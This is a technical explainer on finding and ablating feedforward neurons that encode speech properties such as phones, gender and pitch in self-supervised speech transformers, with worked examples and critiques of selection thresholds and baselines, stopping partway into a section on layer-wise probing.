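# Finding the feedforward neurons that carry speech properties in transformers, and testing them by ablation

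## Background: feedforward neurons in speech transformers and what storing a property means

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and revises them through a stack of blocks, each with the same design but its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and speech models now use it widely. In a speech model, each vector represents a short slice of a recording. After training, the vectors hold enough information for a small classifier to identify the speech sound, the speaker and often the speaker's mood, although nobody programmed the model to identify these.

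Every block contains thousands of simple hidden units called neurons. Researchers have tried to find the neurons that carry a particular property of speech, such as the speaker's gender. They test whether they picked the right ones by switching those neurons off, or by deleting all the others, and measuring what the model can still do.

### The feedforward layer as a sum over neurons

A block has two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for one moment can draw on the rest of the recording. The feedforward layer then works on each position alone. Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it (a residual connection), and a normalization step keeps the numbers in range. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the feedforward layer as

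$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, 512 numbers long in their base model. The matrix $W_1$ expands it to 2,048 hidden units, the maximum turns negative results into zero (a nonlinearity known as ReLU), and $W_2$ projects back down to 512. The $b$ terms are constant offsets, or biases.

These layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Dropping the biases and renaming the matrices, they wrote the layer in a form that also splits into one term per neuron:

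$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=f(xK^{\top})V=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

The layer has $m$ neurons and a nonlinearity $f$. Row $i$ of $K$ is neuron $i$'s key $k_i$, and the match between the key and the input sets the neuron's activation $a_i$, a single number. Row $i$ of $V$ is its value vector $v_i$, which stays fixed after training. The neuron affects the model only by adding $a_i v_i$ to the layer's output.

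*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls each of the two matrices a feedforward layer, whereas most text papers use the term for the pair. It also describes the value vectors as columns of the second matrix, but they are rows under the equation it gives.

### The key-value memory reading

People describe neurons as storage because this sum can be read as a lookup. In a neural memory, the network compares a query with a list of keys and returns the average of the associated values, weighted by how well each key matched. A feedforward layer does almost the same with $x$ as the query. The only formal difference is that a neural memory normalizes its weights to sum to one and a feedforward layer does not. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces this observation to the original transformer authors. Geva and colleagues added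 an inspection of the memory's contents.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampling ten neurons from each layer. For each sampled neuron, the study retrieved the 25 text fragments from the training data that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while neurons in upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows.

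The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of possible next words. In layers 1 to 10, the top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is far above the 0.0004 percent expected from guessing but still a small minority of neurons.

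The experiment supports a weaker claim than the word "memory" suggests. The annotators saw only the strongest triggers, so the patterns they found describe a neuron at its most active and give little information about its moderate activations. They found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which does not suggest one neuron per concept. Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value vector in it. Geva and colleagues expected their findings to hold for other transformers but did not test this. Speech researchers have mainly adopted the part of this account that concerns keys, asking when a neuron activates, because a speech encoder has no vocabulary of next words to compare its value vectors with.

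Single neurons are still a defensible unit of study, although many interpretability researchers prefer features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as a larger set of rarely active units. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared neurons with autoencoder features in language models and found a similar range of interpretability, with the autoencoders slightly ahead on some measures.

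### A layer with three neurons

In a small example, the vectors have two numbers, and the feedforward layer has three neurons and uses ReLU. The input $(2,1)$ comes from a moment of female speech and $(1,3)$ from a moment of male speech.

| Neuron | Key | Value vector | Activation, female | Contribution, female | Activation, male | Contribution, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | (0.5, 1) |
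| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | 1 | (3, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (8, 8) |
| Output | | | | (4, 1) | | (8.5, 9) |

Neuron 2 is active only for the female input and neuron 3 only for the male one, while neuron 1 responds to both. Removing neuron 2 changes the female output from $(4,1)$ to $(1,2)$ and leaves the male output unchanged. Researchers hope to see the same pattern when they ablate neurons in full-scale models, with damage only to the group whose neurons were removed.

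Real speech models often use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that gives small negative outputs for some negative inputs. With GELU, neuron 3 would have an activation of about −0.16 on the female input and would still contribute a little. Deciding whether a neuron is "active" then requires a threshold, and any method for picking neurons has to choose one.

### Three ways to remove a neuron

Researchers remove neurons in three ways, usually under different names. They set the activation to zero, so that neuron 2 contributes $0\times(3,-1)$; overwrite the value vector with zeros, so that it contributes $1\times(0,0)$; or delete the neuron's row from both matrices, which removes the term from the sum. The female output is $(1,2)$ each time. The three methods give identical outputs for every input and any set of neurons, across any number of layers, because each layer passes the same vectors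 to the next. "Erasing" values and "deactivating" neurons are therefore the same intervention, as long as nobody trains the model afterwards.

The equivalence holds only if the activation is set to zero at every position. Some studies make exceptions. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes zeroing activations everywhere except at the first token, which tends to receive a large share of the attention. Zeroing the key instead may not have the same effect, because a neuron with an input bias $b_i$ then has the constant activation $f(b_i)$, which need not be zero. Setting the activation to another value, such as its average, is a different intervention.

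Further training breaks the equivalence. Suppose we ablate neuron 2 and then train the model to restore its old output $(4,1)$ on the female input. If we zeroed only the neuron's value vector, the neuron still activates, so training can correct the vector. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the vector from $(0,0)$ to $(0.3,-0.1)$, a tenth of the way back to its original value. Holding the activation at zero during training blocks that correction, and deleting the neuron leaves no vector to correct.

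The remaining neurons adapt in all three cases. Neuron 1 alone can restore the female output if its value vector moves to $(2,0.5)$, though the male output then shifts from $(8.5,9)$ to $(10,8.5)$. So a score taken right after removal measures how much the trained model depended on the removed neurons, whereas one taken after retraining measures how well the remaining neurons can learn to compensate. Lin and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment in the property-neuron study: they zeroed the value vectors of gender-related neurons in one model, and in another they deleted about 80 percent of all neurons, then trained the rest on 960 hours of speech until the model stopped improving.

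### Gated layers

Recent text models use a feedforward layer with an extra multiplication, and audio-language models built on top of them inherit it. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed the common version, SwiGLU. The sum over neurons survives intact, and only the activation changes:

$$a_i=\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

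In a gated layer, each neuron has three weight vectors: a gate $g_i$, a linear input $u_i$ and the value vector $v_i$. Its activation is the product of the gate and linear input's outputs, measured just before the final matrix, and setting that product to zero still removes the neuron. Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of weights constant, so neuron counts in gated and ungated models are not directly comparable.

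Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation and so subtract its value vector. For example, with $x\cdot g_i=2$ and $x\cdot u_i=-1$, the activation is about −1.76. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ reverses the sign of the activation but, as they also note, leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A selector that counts only positive activations can therefore pick one neuron and reject another that behaves identically.

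### Speech models and the properties of speech

Four models appear repeatedly in this research. All are self-supervised, meaning they learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting parts of the recording that the training procedure hides.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) feeds the raw waveform through convolutional layers that produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Each vector covers a 25-millisecond slice of sound, called a frame. Training hides about half of the frames, and for each hidden frame the model must pick the true content from a set that also contains 100 decoys. The Base version has 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. At 49 frames per second, one second of speech produces about 1.8 million activations. The Large version has 24 blocks with 4,096 neurons each.

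*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) sorts frames into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and then trains the model to predict the cluster of each masked frame. The first round clusters simple acoustic features, and the next round clusters the hidden vectors of the model trained in the first.

MelHuBERT (Lin, Lee and Tang, 2022) is a variant of HuBERT that needs less computation. HuBERT's convolutional layers take up a third of its computation, so MelHuBERT drops them and takes a Mel spectrogram as input. This is a table of energy by time and frequency band, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. MelHuBERT also simplifies the loss to ordinary cross-entropy. Pre-training time fell by 31 percent with similar performance on speech tasks, and the reduced computation helps explain why a small academic group could prune and retrain the model repeatedly.

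*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept HuBERT's prediction task but mixed noise or a second voice into some of the recordings, and trained the model to predict the labels of the original clean speech. This rewards the model for keeping track of the main speaker. *WavLM* also increased the training data to 94,000 hours. The model has gates, but they are in the attention part and do not change the definition of a neuron.

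None of these training objectives uses a label for phone, speaker or emotion, so whatever the models encode about these properties is a by-product of predicting hidden audio. Lin, Lee and Tang acknowledge one exception in HuBERT's recipe, which uses phone labels to choose which layer to cluster.

Speech properties change over different timescales. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cut", and lasts a few frames. Pitch, or f0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz. It changes continuously during voiced sounds and does not exist during unvoiced sounds such as [s]. Speaker identity and gender stay the same for a whole recording, so researchers give every frame the same label, including any silent frames they have not removed. Properties can also be correlated. Average pitch differs between men and women, so a neuron that tracks pitch will appear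 to encode gender unless the method controls for pitch.

### Tasks used as yardsticks

Researchers measure what a model has lost by testing it on standard tasks. Most of these tasks come from *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that trains a small prediction head on a weighted sum of the frozen speech model's layer outputs. The four tasks most relevant here need only a linear head. The scores below for wav2vec 2.0 Base and for plain spectral features, which use no speech model, come from *SUPERB*. The MelHuBERT scores come from *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

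| Task | What the head predicts | Metric | Spectral features | MelHuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone recognition | The sequence of phones in read audiobook speech | Phone error rate, lower is better | 82.01 | 8.17 | 5.74 |
| Speaker identification | Which speaker, from a closed list, is talking | Accuracy (%) | about 0 | 63.96 | 75.18 |
| Emotion recognition | Neutral, happy, sad or angry | Accuracy (%) | 35.39 | 57.52 | 63.43 |
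| Intent classification | The action, object and location in a spoken command | Accuracy (%) | 9.10 | 72.24 | 92.35 |

The phone error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones as a percentage of the phones in the correct transcript. Some papers report speaker identification as an error rate, which is 100 minus the accuracy. Accuracy doesn't apply to pitch, so Lin, Lee and Tang fitted a linear regression from the model's vectors to the logarithm of f0.

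Accuracy has further to fall on some tasks than on others. Guessing among four emotion classes of similar size already gives about 25 percent, so emotion recognition has under 40 points to lose in wav2vec 2.0, against roughly 75 for speaker identification. The result also depends on when the classifier head was trained. If it was trained before the neurons were removed, the drop in accuracy shows how much the existing system relied on them. A new head trained after the removal can usually extract more from what is left than the original head can, so its accuracy shows how much of the property is still recoverable.

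### Three claims inside "store"

The claim that certain neurons store speaker gender can mean three things, and there can be strong evidence for one of them and none for the others.

The weakest claim is presence, which means that someone who saw only these activations could tell a female speaker from a male one. Activation counts and probes provide evidence about this claim. It is easy to satisfy, because the layer computes several thousand activations from its input vector $x$, and anything in $x$ has a fair chance of showing up in some of them. For example, Ye and colleagues trained probes on the feedforward activations of the text model Llama 3.1 8B to predict properties of the input. The probes scored 0.876 with the model's trained weights and 0.837 with randomly initialized ones.

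A model uses neurons for a property if its output causally depends on them when it handles that property. A neuron could activate for every female voice and no male voice, but have a value vector of all zeros. A probe could perfectly distinguish female from male voices using this neuron, but removing it would not change the model's output. Researchers test for use by switching neurons off and comparing the effect with that of switching off an equal number of random neurons. Gradient attribution, the method used to find "knowledge neurons" in text models, estimates the same dependence from the model's gradients. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that deactivating neurons specific to certain music genres in a general audio model changed its accuracy on individual genres, while deactivating random neurons had no effect. Accuracy on country and pop increased, so neurons that a model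 uses can also make it less accurate.

Location, the strongest claim, means that the property lies in these neurons and not elsewhere. A drop in performance after ablation does not establish this. If two neurons have the same key and the same value vector, removing either one does damage, even though the other still carries the same information. Pruning all the other neurons comes closer to testing location. Lin, Cheng and colleagues reason that pruning the others while protecting the important neurons should largely preserve performance. If it does, the protected set is enough, at least after any retraining, but a different set might have been enough too.

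The residual connection makes it even harder to establish where a property is stored. It carries $x$ past the feedforward layer unchanged, so if a neuron in layer 5 detects the speaker's gender from $x$, ablating that neuron leaves the information in $x$, where later layers can still read it.

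## Evidence from activation counts: how property neurons are identified

The simplest way to find the neurons tied to a property is to run labelled recordings through the model and count how often each neuron is active for each label. Lin and colleagues did this for phones, gender and pitch in their 2024 property-neuron study, mostly with MelHuBERT. The method needs no classifier and produces a list of neurons. It gives evidence only of presence, the weakest of the three claims, and the list depends on how researchers define "active" and set the thresholds.

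### From activations to a list of neurons

The procedure has six steps.

1. Label every frame with its phone. Lin and colleagues used forced alignments, which software produces by matching a transcript to the audio and working out when each phone starts and ends.
2. In each frame, rank the layer's neurons by the absolute value of their activation. The top 1 percent count as active. A MelHuBERT layer has 3,072 neurons, so about 31 are active in any frame.
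3. For each phone, calculate how often each neuron is active in that phone's frames. A neuron joins the phone's set if its rate is above 1 percent.
4. Split the frames by the property under study and repeat step 3 within each part. For gender, this gives one set for [ah] spoken by women and another for [ah] spoken by men. For pitch, the cuts are at 129.03 and 179.78 Hz, which divide the speech into three equal parts. Unvoiced consonants drop out because they have no pitch.
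5. For each group, such as female speech, keep the neurons that appear in the sets of at least 80 percent of the group's phones.
6. Remove every neuron that another group of the same property also kept.

Phone classes need no extra split, since each phone belongs to exactly one class. There are 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. If $N_i$ is the set of neurons that group $i$ keeps at step 5, then its group neurons $G_i$ and the property neurons $P$ are

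$$G_i=N_i\setminus\bigcup_{j\neq i}N_j,\qquad P=\bigcup_i G_i$$

Lin and colleagues chose a ranking because GELU has no clear threshold between active and inactive. Taking the absolute value lets negative activations count. This should matter little, since GELU's output never falls below about −0.17 and the 31 largest activations in a layer will usually be well above 0.17 in magnitude.

It is less obvious why a count for gender should go through individual phones, and Lin, Cheng and colleagues raised this question in their 2025 follow-up. One reason is that a neuron may respond to a single sound. Suppose a phone makes up 5 percent of female speech, and a neuron is active in 30 percent of that phone's frames and in no other frames. Its rate over all female speech is 1.5 percent, so a plain count would accept it as a female neuron. The 80 percent rule rejects it because it is active for only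 one of the 39 phones.

The follow-up tested three alternatives, including a count with no split by sound. The original approach did best on three of four tasks when the researchers protected the chosen neurons during pruning. They attribute this to the number of neurons each variant selects, so the result does not show that the split finds neurons more closely tied to the speaker.

### A worked example with five neurons

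Suppose a layer has five neurons. Step 5 keeps neurons 1, 2 and 4 for female speech and neurons 2, 3 and 5 for male speech. Step 6 then gives

$$G_{\text{female}}=\{1,2,4\}\setminus\{2,3,5\}=\{1,4\},\qquad G_{\text{male}}=\{2,3,5\}\setminus\{1,2,4\}=\{3,5\}$$

and the gender neurons are $\{1,3,4,5\}$. Neuron 2 is gone. It might have the longest value vector in the layer, and speaker identification might collapse without it, but the list would be the same, because no step uses the value vectors or the model's output.

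Neuron 2 might also be the best indicator of gender in the layer. Suppose that, for every phone, it is active in 50 percent of female frames and 2 percent of male frames, a 25-fold difference. Both rates are above 1 percent, so step 5 keeps it for both groups and step 6 removes it. Now suppose neuron 1 is active in 1.1 percent of female frames and 0.9 percent of male frames, a 1.2-fold difference. Only the female rate is above 1 percent, so the procedure labels it a female neuron.

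The 80 percent rule has a similarly sharp cutoff. With 39 phones, a neuron must pass for at least 32. One that passes for 32 phones in female speech and 31 in male speech counts as specific to women because of a one-phone difference.

Pitch causes a further problem because it is continuous. A neuron that responds to voices between 120 and 140 Hz is active on both sides of the cut at 129.03 Hz. If it passes in both the low and the middle range, step 6 removes it, however narrow its response. Step 6 also removes a neuron that is active for everything above 129 Hz, although it separates low voices from all others.

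Adding groups makes the subtraction remove more neurons, since a neuron has to be unique among more groups. Lin, Cheng and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced phone labels with automatic clusters of sounds. Their version requires a speaker neuron to pass for every cluster. With their three clusters, an 80 percent rule would require the same. When they used 39 or 100 clusters instead of three, few speaker neurons remained outside the first and last layers. They describe this as an inherent drawback of the approach, and it rules out treating each speaker as a group, which would be the obvious way to find neurons for individual speakers.

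### What "more than 1 percent" means

In every frame, 1 percent of a layer's neurons are active, up to rounding. The average activation rate across the layer's neurons is therefore 1 percent for any phone, speaker or recording. A rate above 1 percent means only that a neuron is more active than the layer's average.

Lin and colleagues call this 1 percent rate chance, and every neuron would have it if 31 neurons were picked at random in each frame. Checking whether a neuron exceeds it in a sample of speech is not a significance test, since a neuron with a lower true rate can exceed it by luck. For example, a neuron whose true rate for some phone is 0.9 percent would measure above 1 percent in about 29 percent of samples of 1,000 independent frames of that phone, and in about 13 percent of samples of 10,000. Neighbouring frames often come from the same sound by the same speaker, so real recordings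 are less informative than their frame counts suggest.

A single parameter sets both the share of neurons that count as active and the rate a neuron must exceed. The 2025 follow-up uses separate symbols for the two thresholds but sets both to 1 percent. Neither paper reports how the lists change at other values.

Because the share is fixed, a neuron can also enter the top 31 only by displacing another. Suppose ten neurons respond strongly to female voices, and no neuron in the layer responds specifically to male ones. In female frames, the ten enter the top 31 and push out the neurons that would otherwise rank 22nd to 31st. The displaced neurons count as active in male frames and inactive in female frames, although their activations are the same in both. If this happens for enough phones, the procedure will list them as male neurons. More generally, the rates add up to the same total for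 each gender, so if some neurons are active more often for women, others must be active more often for men. Finding neurons for both genders is therefore not evidence that the model has dedicated neurons for both.

### How many neurons would pass by luck?

The 80 percent rule gives some protection against noise, because a neuron has to pass for many phones. The protection varies a lot between properties, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Lin and colleagues. Suppose that each phone were an independent coin flip, so that a neuron has an even chance of exceeding the 1 percent rate. An unvoiced-consonant neuron must pass for 8 of 9 phones, since 7 of 9 is only 78 percent. The probability is

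$$P(X\geq 8)=\frac{\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}}{2^9}=\frac{10}{512}\approx 1.95\%$$

and 1.95 percent of 3,072 neurons is 60. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following numbers.

| Group | Phones | Passes needed | Probability under coin flips | Expected neurons out of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 15 | 12 | 1.76% | 54 |
| Voiced consonants | 15 | 12 | 1.76% | 54 |
| Unvoiced consonants | 9 | 8 | 1.95% | 60 |
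| One gender | 39 | 32 | 0.0035% | 0.1 |
| One pitch range | 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 2 |

Subtracting the neurons that two classes share would remove only a few of the neurons selected by chance. About 162 would remain in each layer for phone classes, about seven for pitch, and almost none for gender.

Real activations depart from the coin-flip assumption in both directions. Lin and colleagues found that, for each phone, a small set of neurons is above the 1 percent rate and most are below it, which makes passing by chance less likely. If a neuron had a 30 percent chance of passing for each phone instead of 50 percent, the expected number of chance passes for unvoiced consonants would drop from 60 to about one.

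Dependence between phones has the opposite effect. A neuron that is active for [s] is likely to be active for similar sounds too, and Lin and colleagues' maps of the activation patterns place nasals next to nasals and diphthongs next to diphthongs. If a neuron's results for all nine unvoiced consonants always agreed, half of the layer, or 1,536 neurons, would pass. For gender, the dependence comes from the speakers. The same women supply the frames for all 39 phones, so one talkative woman whose voice activates a particular neuron can raise its rate for most phones at once. The tiny figure for gender in the table is therefore much too low.

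A better baseline would keep these dependencies and break only the link to the property. One could randomly assign the speakers to two made-up genders, rerun the whole procedure, count the neurons it returns, and repeat this many times. The list of neurons found with the real genders would have to be clearly longer than the lists found with the made-up ones. Lin and colleagues do not report such a control.

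### How many property neurons there are, and where they overlap

Lin and colleagues counted the property neurons in each layer of MelHuBERT on part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The middle layers had far fewer gender and pitch neurons than the layers at either end, and the early layers had far more property neurons than the last one. In the first layer, the neurons for phones, gender and pitch together made up much less than the layer's full set of 3,072 neurons.

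The pruning experiment gives a rough idea of how long the lists are. It kept the property neurons for all three properties, including a separate list that treated each phone as its own group, and removed about 80 percent of the model's neurons, leaving an average of about 600 per layer. Coin flips would give about 170, though the problems with that baseline make the comparison weak. The speaker-related lists of Lin, Cheng and colleagues, which combine clusters of sounds with clusters of voices, are longer, averaging 867 neurons per layer in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0.

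Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers need more neurons because the properties are harder to access there. The thresholds may also explain the difference. Suppose the same 20 neurons are among the top 31 in every frame of speech. They take up 20 places but are left off the final list because every group shares them. Only 11 places remain for the other 3,052 neurons, whose average rate falls to 0.36 percent, so each needs almost three times that average to pass the threshold. A layer with many such neurons will therefore tend to have a short list, whatever it encodes. Both papers found neurons like these, active for every kind of speech sound, and removed them for that reason.

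Lin and colleagues also found that activation patterns in the middle layers separate the genders and pitch ranges poorly, which matches the low counts there. They present the match as support for the neuron counts. But both measures come from the same above-or-below-1-percent patterns, so some agreement is expected and does not independently confirm the counts.

Some neurons belong to more than one property. In the first layer, the overlap between gender and pitch is relatively large, and Lin and colleagues say the other layers look similar. They consider this reasonable because the two properties are correlated. Some overlap would occur even by chance, because two unrelated lists of 200 neurons in a layer of 3,072 would share 13 on average.

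Lin and colleagues conditioned on gender and pitch separately, so a neuron that tracks pitch alone could qualify for both lists. Given the overlap, their gender neurons may partly be pitch neurons. Comparing women and men only in frames between 129.03 and 179.78 Hz, where both occur, could separate responses to gender from responses to pitch by showing which gender neurons still qualify.

*What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about* (2021) reported that important neurons in speech models are sometimes shared between properties, and that gender information is carried redundantly by many neurons across the network. If that also holds for MelHuBERT, a list of gender neurons includes only some of the neurons that carry gender, and different thresholds would select a different set.

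### A different definition: activation above zero

Earlier work on text models used a different definition of "active". In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons tied to individual languages and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. They measured how often each neuron was active on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text per language.

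They then selected neurons by entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For each neuron, they rescaled the rates for all languages to sum to one and calculated

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the rescaled rate for language $k$. A neuron that is active mainly for one or two languages has a low $H$. Tang and colleagues took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest values. To assign a neuron to a language, they also required its original rate for that language to exceed the 95th percentile of all rates in the model.

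In the largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 70B, this cut-off was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used the same method and found cut-offs of 0.531 and 0.554 in two smaller models. A neuron on these lists is therefore active for more than half of the tokens in its language. Under the top-1-percent rule, the average neuron is active in one frame out of a hundred, and a neuron can join a phone's set if its rate is just above that. Being "active" is thus a much rarer state in Lin and colleagues' work than in the text studies.

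Entropy also handles graded differences better than set subtraction does. The neuron that was active in 50 percent of female frames and 2 percent of male ones has an entropy of 0.16, using natural logarithms. The neuron with rates of 1.1 and 0.9 percent has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum for two groups. Selecting for low entropy therefore favors the first neuron, which step 6 of Lin and colleagues' procedure discards. But entropy doesn't measure how active a neuron is overall. Rates of 0.5 and 0.02 percent give the same 0.16, so the method also needs a minimum activation rate.

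Entropy also lets a neuron belong to several groups. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, but the lists for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron appears on one and a half lists on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, all of which subtraction would have deleted. The researchers attribute this overlap to characters the two writing systems share.

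Audio researchers have since used the above-zero rule. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* adapted the entropy method to a general audio model with the same layout as wav2vec 2.0 Base. It counts recordings instead of frames, so a neuron's rate is the share of a class's recordings for which its activation is positive. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, counted tokens in three language models that accept speech as input, and used only recordings whose emotion the model had identified correctly. They found that ranking neurons by raw frequency did not isolate emotion-specific neurons. A neuron can be active very often for one emotion because it is active very often for all of them.

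| Study | A neuron is active if | Rate calculated over |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | its absolute activation is in the layer's top 1% | frames of one phone within a group |
| Tang and colleagues | its activation is above zero | tokens in one language |
| *What Do Neurons Listen To?* | its activation is above zero | recordings of one class |
| Zhao and colleagues | its activation is above zero | tokens from correctly identified recordings |

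A rule that selects a fixed share of neurons will return that share even if no neuron has a real preference. Selecting one percent of the audio model's 36,864 neurons, for example, always gives about 370. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* provides a check on this, because it selected neurons separately in two speech collections, one of celebrity interviews and one of actors performing emotions. The neurons for female speech in one collection overlapped mainly with those for female speech in the other, and the same was true for male speech. Noise in a single dataset would not produce that match. The overlap was negligible in a model with the same design that was trained on labelled sounds instead.

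The replication has limits. In the interview collection, the study divided 1,500 recordings by both gender and nationality, with 35 countries, which makes up to 70 classes of about 21 recordings each. The rates for many classes are therefore rough. A neuron that only tracks pitch would replicate just as well.

### Choosing between the definitions

The above-zero rule avoids the competition for places, because one neuron's activation does not affect whether another's is above zero. It also gives the same result when a ReLU neuron's weights are rescaled without changing its output. If we divide the neuron's key and bias by ten and multiply its value vector by ten, it contributes the same output and its activation is positive for the same inputs. But the activation is ten times smaller, so the neuron may drop out of the top 1 percent. The top-1-percent rule can therefore include a neuron in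 one model and exclude it in another that computes the same function. GELU does not allow this exact exchange, but a small activation with a long value vector can still contribute more than a large activation with a short one.

The above-zero rule ignores how strongly a neuron activates. An activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, so a neuron that is weakly positive for male voices and strongly positive for female voices looks the same for both. The top-1-percent rule would separate the two if only the strong activations reached the top 31.

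In gated layers, Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both check the sign of the gate, $\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)$, rather than the sign of its product with the linear input. This avoids the sign-flip problem that Gerstner and Schütze identified, because the flip does not change the gate. But a neuron with a positive gate still counts as active when its linear input is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing.

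Zero is not a natural boundary in these models either. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that negative activations can also carry information. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the 75th percentile of activations on English text was −0.05 and the 90th was 0.17. An above-zero rule would therefore count very roughly 10 to 25 percent of activations as active, much more than Lin and colleagues' 1 percent.

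Mondal and colleagues proposed counting a neuron as relevant when its activation exceeds the 90th percentile. They describe this in the text as a percentile of the overall distribution of activations, but their formula uses the neuron's own 90th percentile in the language in question. Taken literally, the formula cannot rank neurons, because every neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile about 10 percent of the time, just as the average rate under the top-1-percent rule is 1 percent whatever the data. The method works only with a shared cut-off, like the one described in the text.

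With that caveat, their comparison shows how much the definition of "active" can matter. In the same two text models, their method and the entropy method selected largely different neurons. The methods also rank neurons differently, so the definition may not account for all of the disagreement. None of these studies compares the top-1-percent and above-zero rules in the same speech model.

### What co-occurrence cannot show

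Even with no noise and well-chosen thresholds, a list of neurons would show only that certain neurons tend to be active when certain people speak, not why. A neuron on the female list might respond to breathiness, or to a microphone that recorded more women than men. Splitting the frames by phone controls only for differences in which sounds the two groups produce.

Co-occurrence also does not show that the model relies on the neurons, so Lin and colleagues followed their counts with the erasing and pruning experiments.

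A neuron's absence from the list is equally hard to interpret. For example, 400 neurons might each be active in 3 percent of female frames and 2 percent of male frames. The procedure would discard them all because each is above 1 percent for both groups, even though about 12 would be active in a typical female frame and 8 in a typical male one. If the neurons and frames were independent, the average count over one second of speech would distinguish female from male speech almost perfectly. Counting each neuron separately misses their combined information, which a classifier that reads many neurons at once can pick up.

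## Evidence from probes: layer-wise analysis compared with neuron-level analysis

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as the phone or the speaker's gender, from the internal vectors of a frozen speech model. Most speech studies use probes to compare whole layers. A few also use the trained probe's weights to rank individual units.

### How layer-wise probing works

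For each layer, researchers run labelled recordings through the frozen model and save the vector $h$ that the block outputs at each frame. For labels that apply to a whole recording, such as gender, they usually average the recording's vectors first. A linear probe gives every class $c$ a score and picks the class with the highest one:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)$$

Training changes only the probe's weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$. Plotting accuracy on held-out recordings for each layer shows where the property is easiest to read. For pitch regressions, the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In an early example of this approach, *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) trained phone classifiers on the layers of a speech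 recognizer.

In a Base model, the vector that a probe reads at a given layer has 768 numbers and includes the output of every earlier block, added through the residual connection, whereas property neurons are among the 3,072 activations inside the feedforward layer. A high phone score at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that layer 8's neurons detect phones, because the information may have come from layer 7.

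### Where phones, pitch and speaker traits are easiest to read

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) made an early comparison of eleven models in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's numbers that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the labels. In wav2vec 2.0, phone information peaked in the middle layers and dropped near the top, where the vectors became more similar to the model's input again. In HuBERT and WavLM, it peaked in higher layers. Pasad and colleagues linked this difference to the training targets. Wav2vec 2.0 has to recover features of the input, while HuBERT and WavLM predict clusters taken from a middle layer of an earlier model.

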